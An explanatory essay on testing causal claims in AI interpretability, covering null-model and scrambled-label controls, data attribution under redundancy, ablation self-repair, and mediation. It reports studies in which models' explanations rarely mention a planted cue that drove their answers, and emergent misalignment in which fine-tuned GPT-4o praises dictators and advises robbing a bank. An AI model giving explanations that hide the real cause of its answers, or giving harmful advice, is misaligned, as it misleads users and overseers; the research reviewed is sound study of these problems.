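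*Go Figure* (2025), which repeated the dead salmon result with another dead fish, points out that researchers who run thousands of tests have to correct for the number of tests. That lesson is narrower than the claim that brain imaging is unreliable, which people often cite the salmon to prove.

### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls an analysis a "dead salmon" if it finds an explanation in a system that has no relevant mechanism. A network with random weights is an obvious test for this because it has learned nothing. The paper cites such false discoveries from probing, causal abstraction and several other methods. For example, Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable autoencoder features in transformers with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

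The paper's example uses BERT with randomized weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from movie reviews through it and found the main directions in which each layer's activations varied. They tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a probe trained on the activations also did better than chance.

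Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but not the probe's accuracy, which isn't due to chance. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still detect words like "terrible". Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network computes sentiment.

The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example for a "flattery feature" |
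|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the seed, the sample or the number of tests | The feature appears in one sample of prompts and not in the next |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | Researchers look for one direction, but flattery depends on no single direction |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different features each account for the same flattering replies |
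| Mismatch between estimand and claim | The study measures one quantity and the claim concerns another | A probe can read flattery from the activations, so researchers say the feature causes it |

The BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem because better uncertainty estimates do not resolve it.

To measure how much of a result would appear anyway, researchers can run the same method on null models, which keep much of the original's structure but lack the mechanism in question. Randomizing all the weights removes everything the model learned. Randomizing only the later layers shows what those layers add to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token. Other options are partly trained checkpoints, random rotations of the activations and shuffled labels. The test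 is then

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of null models)

With 100 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers applied this test to three probing results. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomized copies, though the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the randomized copies.

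The third result was about whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. Predicting latitude and longitude from the token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Passing the embeddings through randomized layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the randomized ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

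Random networks are a good comparison for claims about what a model has learned to represent, but they are less useful for claims about how a feature affects behavior. For example, researchers can't use a network that produces gibberish to test whether removing a feature reduces flattery. They can instead keep the trained model and compare different edits to it.

The choice of edit can change what an experiment appears to show. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to play chess using "latent thoughts", activations that the model feeds back into itself in place of written reasoning. On 100 test positions, it made a legal move 48% of the time. Replacing the thoughts with zeros lowered this to 1%, but the rate stayed at 48% when they were replaced with random vectors of the same length as an average thought, or with one average thought for every board. Apparently,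 the model made little use of the thoughts' content and failed with zeros because it had never encountered them in training. The zero test alone would have suggested that the model depended on that content.

### A planted cue

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) built controls of this kind for the harder question of whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. To plant a cause, the experiment added a sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a certain option, always a wrong one. The model answered each question with and without this cue, then had to continue the sentence "Why did you choose (X)? Because", where X was the option named in the cue.

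| Model | Rise in choosing the cued option | Explanations that mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

The cue caused many of the answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned it. The model may have invented a justification from the answer alone, or the cue may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. The text looks the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh examined the activations.

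The experiment measured the model's probabilities for the first token of its explanation. An effect of 1 means that an edit moved these probabilities as much as they move when the prompt is changed so that the cue names a different wrong option. That prompt change moves the probabilities slightly, so the cue has some influence on how the explanation begins. The open question is whether the tested parts of the model carry that influence.

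### Three favorable results and their controls

The first method ranked components, such as attention heads, by how much they contributed to the cue's effect. The top 24 recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect on the explanation as random components of the same kind from the same layers. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2. The effect was also only 0.57 times its standard deviation, again below the required 2. In earlier work with a differently worded cue, the same method found 24 of 476 components that recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the *answer*, so it can detect a strong effect.

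The second method, which the paper calls transport, patched activations from the run in which Qwen3-1.7B answered into the run in which it explained. This had an effect of 0.194, about a fifth of the cue swap. But a patch from a run with a different cue had an effect of 0.189. Splitting the effect into a part common to both patches and a part that depends on the cue gives

generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.19

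cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

The patch had put activations from the cue's words onto other words, and Eftekharizadeh traced the generic part of the effect to this misalignment. After a correction, the cue-specific part was still indistinguishable from zero. Patching from a run whose cue named a nonexistent option again produced a sizable generic effect and no cue-specific effect.

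The third method was the only one of the three that Eftekharizadeh ran on the final held-out questions in every model. Eftekharizadeh first fitted directions in the activations that distinguish the options a cue can name. On held-out questions, these directions predicted how activations differ between cues with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. Eftekharizadeh then either ablated the relevant direction or replaced its value with the one from a run with the other cue.

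Each edit had two controls, a random direction drawn to match the way activations naturally vary and a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels. For the refusal direction described earlier, a scrambled-label control would mean shuffling the "refuse" and "answer" labels among the 64 prompts, then subtracting the averages as before. The new direction comes from the same prompts and arithmetic, but its labels carry no information about refusal.

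In Qwen3-1.7B, ablating the cue direction had no detectable effect, so there was nothing for the controls to explain. In Qwen3-8B, patching had a statistically detectable effect, but it was about 0.01% of the cue swap and did not pass the test of specificity. Llama-3.2-3B gave the strongest result. The table shows the effect of ablation as a percentage of the cue swap, with three random seeds for each control:

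| Direction removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the cue | 0.28% |
| Random, matched to natural variation | −0.10%, −0.03%, −0.07% |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.18%, 0.22%, 0.17% |

The scrambled-label directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size. A researcher who had used only the random direction would have missed this and concluded that the effect was specific to the cue. The cue direction may still have some effect of its own, since the difference between it and the scrambled directions was statistically distinguishable from zero in two of the three seeds. But that difference is only about a third of the apparent effect, which was itself tiny.

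Other work has also found that a random direction can be too easy a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with directions derived from particular tasks, and a random control alone would have made the steering look successful in both. In a Llama model, the right task's direction had an effect of 0.824, and four comparison directions of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right direction had an effect of 0.544 and a random one only 0.175, but three directions with more structure had effects between 0.612 and 0.665.

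### The model that passed

Eftekharizadeh set the criteria for success before examining the final test questions. The cue direction's effect had to be distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be less than half as large, even at the upper end of its confidence interval. The control's effect also had to be close to zero in absolute terms.

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested after the other three models, met this rule for patching but not for ablation. Its patching effect was 0.047% of the cue swap's effect and exceeded both controls in all three seeds. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass and gives two other possible explanations.

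The patch along the cue direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled-label patch and about twelve times as much as the random one. The scrambled-label patch had 16% to 23% of the cue patch's effect. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled-label patch as large as the cue patch would have had roughly half of its effect, which is about the rule's threshold.

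The other possible explanation is that the effect might reflect whether the cue agreed with the answer, rather than which option the cue named. The answer to be explained stayed the same when the cue changed, so the original cue agreed with it and the new cue contradicted it. A larger sample would not separate these two possibilities.

### Calculating the excess

All these comparisons treat the evidence for a feature as the excess of its effect over that of a matched control:

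excess = effect of the tested edit − effect of the matched control

Suppose that removing a "flattery direction" lowers a model's flattery rate from 40% to 28%:

| Direction removed | Flattery rate | Fall | Average size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery direction | 28% | 12 points | 6 units |
| Random direction | 39% | 1 point | 6 units |
| Direction from scrambled labels | 32% | 8 points | 6 units |

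The 12-point fall is 11 points larger than the fall from the random direction, but only 4 points larger than the 8-point fall from the scrambled-label direction. Two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from something other than the information in the labels.

Comparing the sizes of the edits can also change the conclusion. Ablation may remove a large projection for one direction and a small one for another, even if both directions have length 1. Suppose the scrambled-label edits had averaged only 2 units and lowered flattery by 3 points. The excess would then appear to be 9 points, but a scrambled-label edit of 6 units might have lowered flattery by 9 points, leaving an excess of 3.

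Comparing an intervention with a control can make its effect look larger as well as smaller. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering an OLMo model toward social content raised a measure of social content in its output by about 17 points compared with no steering, and steering away from it lowered the measure by about 24. Steering along a single random direction at the same strength also lowered the measure, by 6.6 points. Compared with this control, the increase was larger, at 23.7 points, and the decrease was smaller, at 17.8. Several random directions would have made a better control, since another one might have raised the measure.

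### Choosing the layer and the questions

Researchers who try an intervention at every layer and report only the one where it works face the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon study. With 30 independent tests and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

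Eftekharizadeh avoided this by using separate questions to choose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, before looking at any intervention. But a cue in the prompt is easiest to read soon after it enters the network, so this method selected layers 2 and 3, and the explanation may depend on the cue in other layers. Researchers could instead search for the layer with the largest effect, provided that they run the same search for the control and use new questions for the final comparison.

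Testing on new questions matters even after the layer is fixed. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the cue direction had 0.18% of the cue swap's effect on one set of questions, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the final test questions, the figure was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero. Without the final test, Eftekharizadeh would have reported an effect that did not hold on new questions.

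### What a pass and a failure mean

Passing a control is necessary for a causal claim but not sufficient, as the fourth model shows. A failure is harder to interpret. Eftekharizadeh takes it to mean only that the causal claim is "not established", because the explanation might depend on the cue through another layer, through several tokens at once, or through a pattern that no single direction captures. The experiment therefore doesn't determine whether these models use the cue when they explain themselves.

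How much a failed test rules out depends on how precise the estimate is. In the corrected patching test on Qwen3-1.7B, the confidence interval for the cue-specific part ran from −2.0% to 1.1% of the cue swap. This is good evidence against a large cue-specific effect of that patch, whereas an interval from −50% to 50% would have ruled out very little. The result is not evidence against such an effect from other patches.

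The written explanations were a much less sensitive measure. More than 96% of the edits, including the controls, left the text identical, because the software always chose the most likely token and the edits rarely changed which token that was. Unchanged text therefore did not show that an edit had no effect on the model.

### Are these controls too strict or too costly?

A real cause may fail a scrambled-label control, because the scrambled direction can retain part of the real one. *SteerCheck* (2026) studies a version for paired prompts, which randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, and warns that the result may still be related to the original direction. In the extreme case, every pair differs by the same vector. Unless the flipped differences cancel exactly, their average is then a multiple of that vector, and scaling it to length 1 gives the original direction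 or its reverse. Ablating the scrambled direction would then have the same effect as ablating the original, so a real cause would fail the test.

Researchers can report how closely the scrambled directions align with the tested one. If they are nearly parallel, the control cannot distinguish a real cause from a false one, which is another reason to treat a claim that fails the control as "not established".

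An intervention can also pass strict controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested 109 combinations of settings and found an average steering effect of 0.124 on its scale, while three kinds of control averaged close to zero. The first used random directions of the same length, the second used shuffled labels, and the third used directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The study cautions that even this result does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of the behavior.

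Stricter tests miss some real effects. Bennett and colleagues acknowledged this about corrections in brain imaging but thought researchers still had to use them. They accepted looser thresholds for choosing a region to test later on independent data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

A strict test loses less information when researchers report every result, including those that fail. *Go Figure* describes a project in which about 70 teams analyzed the same brain scans. The teams often disagreed about which regions were active, but many of their maps were strongly correlated before anyone applied a threshold. Similarly, the range of 61% to 76% for Llama-3.2-3B is more informative than the word "failed", especially to a reader who thinks the 50% limit is arbitrary.

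These controls require no retraining, so the compute they need is a weaker objection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of them take a single run of the model or less, and that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. Twenty null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 ≈ 0.048. Fitting a direction to scrambled labels also reuses the original activations, so the main extra computation is running the model again with each control edit.

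## What follows if removing the suspected cause changes nothing?

If researchers remove a dataset or a feature and the behavior stays the same, the suspected cause may still have had an effect, because something else may have been enough to produce the behavior. This can happen even when the experiment is precise.

In a new invented example, a developer trains a model on customer-service conversations and on a collection of fan mail. Retraining on different combinations gives these results:

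| Training data | Flattery rate |
|---|---|
| Both datasets | 40% |
| Customer-service conversations only | 40% |
| Fan mail only | 40% |
| Neither | 0% |

If two training datasets are each enough to make a model flatter users, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both ends the flattery. This is called overdetermination. Repeating each single removal with more random seeds would not reveal it, and a developer who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that neither dataset causes the flattery.

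Training on the conversations has an effect of 0 points on flattery if the model also trains on the fan mail, and 40 points if it does not. Both figures are correct. Dropping only the conversations would therefore not reduce the flattery, but they may still have helped teach the model to flatter.

### Causes that work in sets

Rothman's component causes, which produce a disease only in combination, help to explain such cases. Rothman and Greenland call each complete set minimally sufficient, meaning that its components together produce the disease and none is redundant. A disease can have several such sets, and a component may belong to one or all of them. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) gives Rothman's example of cholera. Drinking contaminated water is not enough to cause cholera, but it is necessary if every sufficient set includes it.

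Suppose the model in the example flatters people only if the developer also rewards agreeable answers. Either the conversations or the fan mail, combined with the reward, is then sufficient to produce flattery. The model will still flatter people if the developer removes only the conversations, but it will stop if the developer removes the reward. A developer who finds that removing any single dataset changes nothing should therefore look for a cause that the possible mechanisms share. The component-cause model can't identify those mechanisms by itself because, as Höfler notes, several of them are often compatible with the same measured effect.

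Legal theorists use a similar idea to define the cause of a single event. Under the NESS test, a factor is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that were actually present. The conversations pass because they and the reward were sufficient together, and the reward alone was not. The fan mail passes for the same reason. A collection of train timetables fails because any sufficient set that includes it would still be sufficient without it. Under the more familiar "but-for" test, a factor is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and both the conversations and the fan mail fail.

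Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach a similar result by allowing other facts to be changed before the but-for test is applied. If the fan mail is removed, for example, the flattery depends on the conversations. This approach needs limits on the allowed changes. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) warns that the new values may be new causes. For example, if blunt book reviews replaced the fan mail, the reviews could be a new cause.

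Tests of this kind can count many things as causes. Suppose a model needs at least 60 examples to learn a habit, and the training data contains 100. Removing any 40 changes nothing, yet each of the 100 is necessary to some sufficient group of 60, so all of them pass the NESS test. This seems reasonable as a description of how the model learned the habit, but it gives the developer no reason to remove one example instead of another.

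### Attribution decay in image models

Large training sets may often have this kind of redundancy. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. They asked how a generated image would differ if the training data had lacked a single image, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist.

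For each generated image, they omitted each unit in turn and regenerated the image from the same noise. The *counterfactual radius* is the largest distance between the original image and any new version. If it is small, no single unit made much difference to the image.

Retraining a model without each unit of training data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers built diffusion ensembles. An ensemble averages the predictions of several component models, each trained on a different but overlapping part of the data. To remove a unit, they switch off every component that trained on it.

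The assignment of units to components ensures that switching off one unit's components never completely removes another unit. With four components, for example, each unit can be assigned to a different pair, which allows six units. If one unit is assigned to components 1 and 2, every other unit is assigned to at least one of components 3 and 4, which stay on when 1 and 2 are switched off. The number of possible units grows quickly with the number of components, and 22 components are enough for 705,432 units.

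Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius roughly followed an inverse power law:

average radius ≈ c × N⁻ᵏ

where N is the number of training images and c and k are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in data therefore shrinks the radius by about the same factor. The fit had an R² of 0.85 when they compared images pixel by pixel and 0.59 when they compared their content. They call this decline *attribution decay*. In a model that produced purely black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 images did not change by a single pixel, whichever unit was missing.

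One possible explanation is that a single image makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. To test this, the researchers divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 units, so that removing one unit always removed about 1% of the data, whatever the dataset's size. The radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

Another concern is that switching off components leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining without the unit would, as Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*. If components that train on more data also agree more closely, losing some of them would change the image less. The radius could then shrink even if single images had the same influence as before.

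Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the experiment by retraining ordinary diffusion models. They trained one model on each full set, of 256 and 1,024 digits, and one for each possible omission, for a total of 1,282. The radius was again significantly smaller for the larger set, even though it had four times as many chances for one omission to have a large effect. This is good evidence that the ensembles did not create the decline, but it covers only simple images and small datasets.

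### Does no change mean no responsibility?

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output." He adds that if the same is true of every other piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

The but-for test checks whether a behavior changes when the suspected cause is removed, and it fails when causes are redundant. In the flattery example, removing only the conversations or only the fan mail changes nothing, so the test would rule out each of them. Yet removing both eliminates the flattery. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy explains attribution decay, because large datasets repeat important features in many places. If they are right, many of the images that change nothing when removed may still have helped teach the model those features.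 Removing images one at a time cannot distinguish such an image from an irrelevant one.

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, lists as a limitation that it does not consider removing several sources together. But it does include a test that treats all the images of one class, such as one digit, as a single source. Removing that source generally made the models produce the class less often. An image of a 7 may be dispensable while the other 7s remain, even though the 7s matter as a group.

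The 2026 paper is more careful than Dai's argument in stating that the findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups. They show that often no single image, person or artist was necessary for an output. This result is important, especially for privacy, but something can contribute to an output without being necessary for it.

Attribution decay also has exceptions. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which models trained on about a billion images produced near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. They did not test language models, but they expect attribution decay in other kinds of models too, because they think the redundancy comes from the data. Redundancy probably varies a lot in text, since millions of documents can teach a model where to put a comma but perhaps only one contains a particular phone number.

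### Removing suspects together

The direct remedy is to remove suspected causes in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. Twenty datasets form 190 pairs and 1,048,575 groups of any size, and testing each group requires retraining the model separately, preferably with several seeds.

One can use fewer training runs by removing all 20 suspected datasets and then restoring each one by itself. Including the full training set and the 20 single removals, this takes 42 versions of the training data. This identifies any dataset that is enough by itself to cause flattery, such as the conversations or the fan mail, but would miss two datasets that cause it only in combination. If removing all 20 changes nothing, the flattery did not depend on them as a group, though something outside the group may still have made them redundant.

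Training on random halves of the data, as researchers do to fit datamodels, works well for two redundant datasets. But with ten, only about one in 512 random halves leaves out all of the other nine. It is therefore better to remove data in groups chosen by content, such as everything that contains compliments.

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing a whole group, such as an artistic style, from an image model. It uses *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove a group's influence from a finished model, instead of retraining. On one image collection, this was about 100 times faster than retraining and identified the main contributing groups more reliably than image similarity or scores for single examples. But it removes one group at a time, so removing one of two similar groups could still change little because the other remains.

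Murata and colleagues avoid this problem in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* by building an image model from a shared base and a separate component for each source. When they leave out any set of sources and recombine the remaining components, they get exactly the model they would have built without those sources. They can therefore see which sources are indispensable to an image and which can replace one another. The method cannot analyze an existing model trained on all its data together, and it does not remove the influence of the base model's training data.

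People who want to divide credit or payment sometimes use *Shapley values*, which average a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. In the flattery example, the conversations add 40 points if they come first and nothing if they come second, so they average 20 points, and so does the fan mail. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but neither dataset has a 20-point effect in any of the four versions of the training data.

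### When a network compensates for an ablation

Ablating part of a trained network can also have a misleadingly small effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's score, also reduced it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in score. If such a layer contributed 10 units to an answer's score, removing it would therefore lower the score by only about 3.

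Removing a component may change nothing because a backup takes over, which is often called self-repair. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes this from overdetermination using two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit together and either would have broken it, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's is only a backup, which philosophers call preemption. Similarly, a backup component may do nothing in the intact model and yet hide the importance of the component it replaces. By 2024, Mueller wrote, researchers had found preemption in language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large ones, where the effects of several components usually add up.

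In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backups in GPT-2 on a task where the model names the person who receives something from John. The model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one was 2.57. Removing the three attention heads that normally supply the name changed this preference by only 0.28. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

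A fully dormant backup has no effect when removed from the intact model, and neither does an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by a difference:

backup score = effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

This method requires two ablations per head instead of a search through every combination of heads. It scored a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers first removed three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, no better than guessing. To use the method, researchers must already know the main heads.

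It may be wrong to think of these components as backups that switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many are *counterweights* that oppose the main component all the time. They gradually changed the main signal in four models that were judging whether statements were true, and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the answer:

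contribution = b + γλ

A counterweight's contribution is b + γλ, where γ is negative and λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. If b is 1 and γ is −3, the contribution is −2 in the intact model, −0.5 at half strength and 1 when the signal is gone. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat as the signal weakened and then rise.

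Of the 81 neurons and directions that the main signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues chose these 81 for promoting or suppressing words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

If ablating a component activates a dormant backup, the component may have produced the behavior even though the model could do without it. If ablation instead weakens a counterweight, meaning another component that was already cancelling most of the first one's effect, the small change in behavior correctly measures the ablated component's net contribution. Researchers can often distinguish the two cases by removing the other component from the intact model. Removing a dormant backup should change nothing, while removing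 an active counterweight should strengthen the behavior.

### Did one work produce one output?

Courts that hear claims about disease also separate general claims from single cases, as Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie explain in *Causality and Association* (2007). To apply a general finding to one person, epidemiologists use the *probability of causation*:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

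where RR is the risk ratio. Among British doctors, the heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers, so the probability that smoking caused such a death is 31/32, or about 97%. Korea has used calculations of this kind since 2005 in compensation cases over cancers related to radiation, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*.

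In the original flattery example, RR is 1.6 and the formula gives 37.5%, the lower limit calculated earlier. This is the exact probability only if the dataset never prevents flattery. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking, points out that a ratio above 2 implies a probability above 50%, but that the probability can exceed 50% even when the ratio is below 2. The ratio must also be free of confounding, and the case must be typical of the group.

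The formula can also miss a cause that only makes an outcome happen sooner. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with two pairs of twins, with one twin in each pair exposed. In the first pair, both twins die during the study, but the exposed twin dies earlier. In the second pair, both survive. By the end, half of the exposed twins and half of the unexposed twins have died, so RR is 1 and the probability of causation is zero, although the exposure hastened a death. Similarly, a model might learn a style from a novel early in training that it would have learned from later novels anyway.

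Redundancy produces the same result. In the example with two sufficient datasets, RR is 40/40 = 1 for each dataset, so each one's probability of causation is zero. The probability for the two datasets together is 100%, because the model never flatters when both are removed.

Suppose a novelist claims that a model's paragraph came from one of their books. With the book in its training data, the model writes that paragraph in 1 of every 1,000 replies to a certain prompt, and without the book in 1 of every 1,100. The ratio of these rates (RR) is 1.1, so the probability of causation is at least 9%. If the paragraph is a long passage copied word for word, the rate without the book might be 1 in a million, which raises that minimum to 99.9%. But if many websites quote the passage, removing the book alone may change nothing. A more useful test would remove every copy of the passage. This could show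 that the model learned it from the novelist's text, but not from which copy.

Resemblance to a training example is much weaker evidence of causation than a removal test. Dai and Gifford trained a model on 50,000 artworks and found that the training image closest to one of its outputs was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. When they removed all of Jones's works, the model produced almost the same image. The model did not need his paintings to make the image, although they may have been among many that taught it to produce such landscapes.

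Dai and Gifford also suggest that unattributability could appear to refute *access*, one of the elements courts use to establish copyright infringement. But a training log can show that a developer used a work even if removing that work leaves the output the same. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom MIT quotes, expects courts to need other methods for assessing copying. If an output changes only when a whole group of works is missing, an artist in that group has some evidence that their work was one of many that contributed, but not that it alone produced the output.

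## Can data and internal features be joined in one causal chain?

Developers sometimes want to claim that a dataset made a model flatter people *through* a particular feature. If so, they could monitor the feature during training to catch flattery early, or keep the dataset and block the feature.

To claim that training data causes a behavior by changing an internal feature, researchers need evidence of three things. Training on the data must change the feature more than training on similar data without the suspected content does. Changing the feature must change the behavior. And if researchers stop the feature from changing, the data's effect on the behavior must shrink by the amount the claim attributes to the feature.

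Evidence that the data changes the feature and that the feature changes the behavior is not enough to show that the data causes the behavior through the feature. The customer-service conversations might raise a flattery feature too little to affect any replies, even if steering the feature much higher makes the model flatter everyone.

### How much of the effect passes through the feature?

Epidemiologists use *mediation analysis* to divide an effect into an indirect part, which passes through a mediator, and a direct part, which does not. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* examines how much of smoking's effect on strokes passes through wider venules (very small veins). Epidemiologists can't replace a smoker's venules with a non-smoker's, so they have to estimate the indirect effect from observations, which requires assumptions about confounders. Researchers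 can make this kind of swap in a model using cross-model activation patching, which *Specialist Mediators* (2026) describes. They keep the prompt fixed and replace the model's activations with those from another version of the model.

In a new invented example, a model flatters users in 5% of replies before fine-tuning and in 40% afterward. Researchers swap the value of a flattery feature between the two versions:

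| | Feature at its original value | Feature at its fine-tuned value |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model | 15% | 40% |

Fine-tuning raised flattery from 5% to 40%. Resetting the feature to its original value in the fine-tuned model lowered flattery to 15%, so the feature appears to account for 25 of the 35 added points. Setting the feature to its fine-tuned value in the original model raised flattery to 20%, so by this test the feature appears to account for only 15 points.

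Both figures are correct. The 25 points are what a developer would gain by resetting the feature in the fine-tuned model. The 15 points are what the feature would do if fine-tuning had changed nothing else. They differ because of an interaction, meaning that the feature's effect depends on the rest of the model:

interaction = 40 − 15 − 20 + 5 = 10 points

The total of 35 therefore consists of 15 points from the feature alone, 10 from all the other changes alone, and 10 that require both.

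*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives a medical example. Acid reflux damages the esophagus, and the damage can lead to cancer. But the damage heals if the reflux stops, so it is dangerous only while the reflux continues. Similarly, fine-tuning might strengthen the flattery feature and also give it more influence by weakening the model's habit of criticizing bad work.

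The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or log-odds. In log-odds, the feature's effect is slightly smaller in the fine-tuned model (1.33) than in the original (1.56). The same change in log-odds changes a percentage more when it starts near 50% than near zero, and this accounts for the whole 10-point interaction.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two directions of patching differ by exactly this interaction term. The term tends to be small when the two runs are similar. In one test, where the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the two directions' rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996, but on a task about names, the correlation in one version of GPT-2 was 0.15. Fine-tuning can change many parts of a model at once, so researchers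 who compare a model before and after fine-tuning should report the results from both directions.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best-studied candidate for a full chain is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about things other than code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

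The control dataset presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on it caused much less broad misalignment, so neither the code nor the additional training was enough to explain the effect. The apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered. This experiment tests whether the data changes the behavior, but not whether any internal feature does.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), adds an internal feature to the causal chain. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and separately on correct advice about the same subjects. Only the bad advice caused broad misalignment. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

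They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones they examined, which is good evidence that bad advice changes the feature more than correct advice does.

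Steering provided evidence that the feature affects behavior. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. But subtracting a direction is different from resetting the feature to its original value. Steering a model strongly away from toxic characters might improve its behavior whatever caused the problem, so these results don't show how much of the bad advice's effect passed through the feature.

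Another experiment varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while measured misalignment was still 0%. Misalignment had appeared by 25% for health advice and by 75% for code. The feature may therefore be a useful early warning, but a small rise in its activity was not enough to produce measurable misalignment.

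### Do the same features pass both tests?

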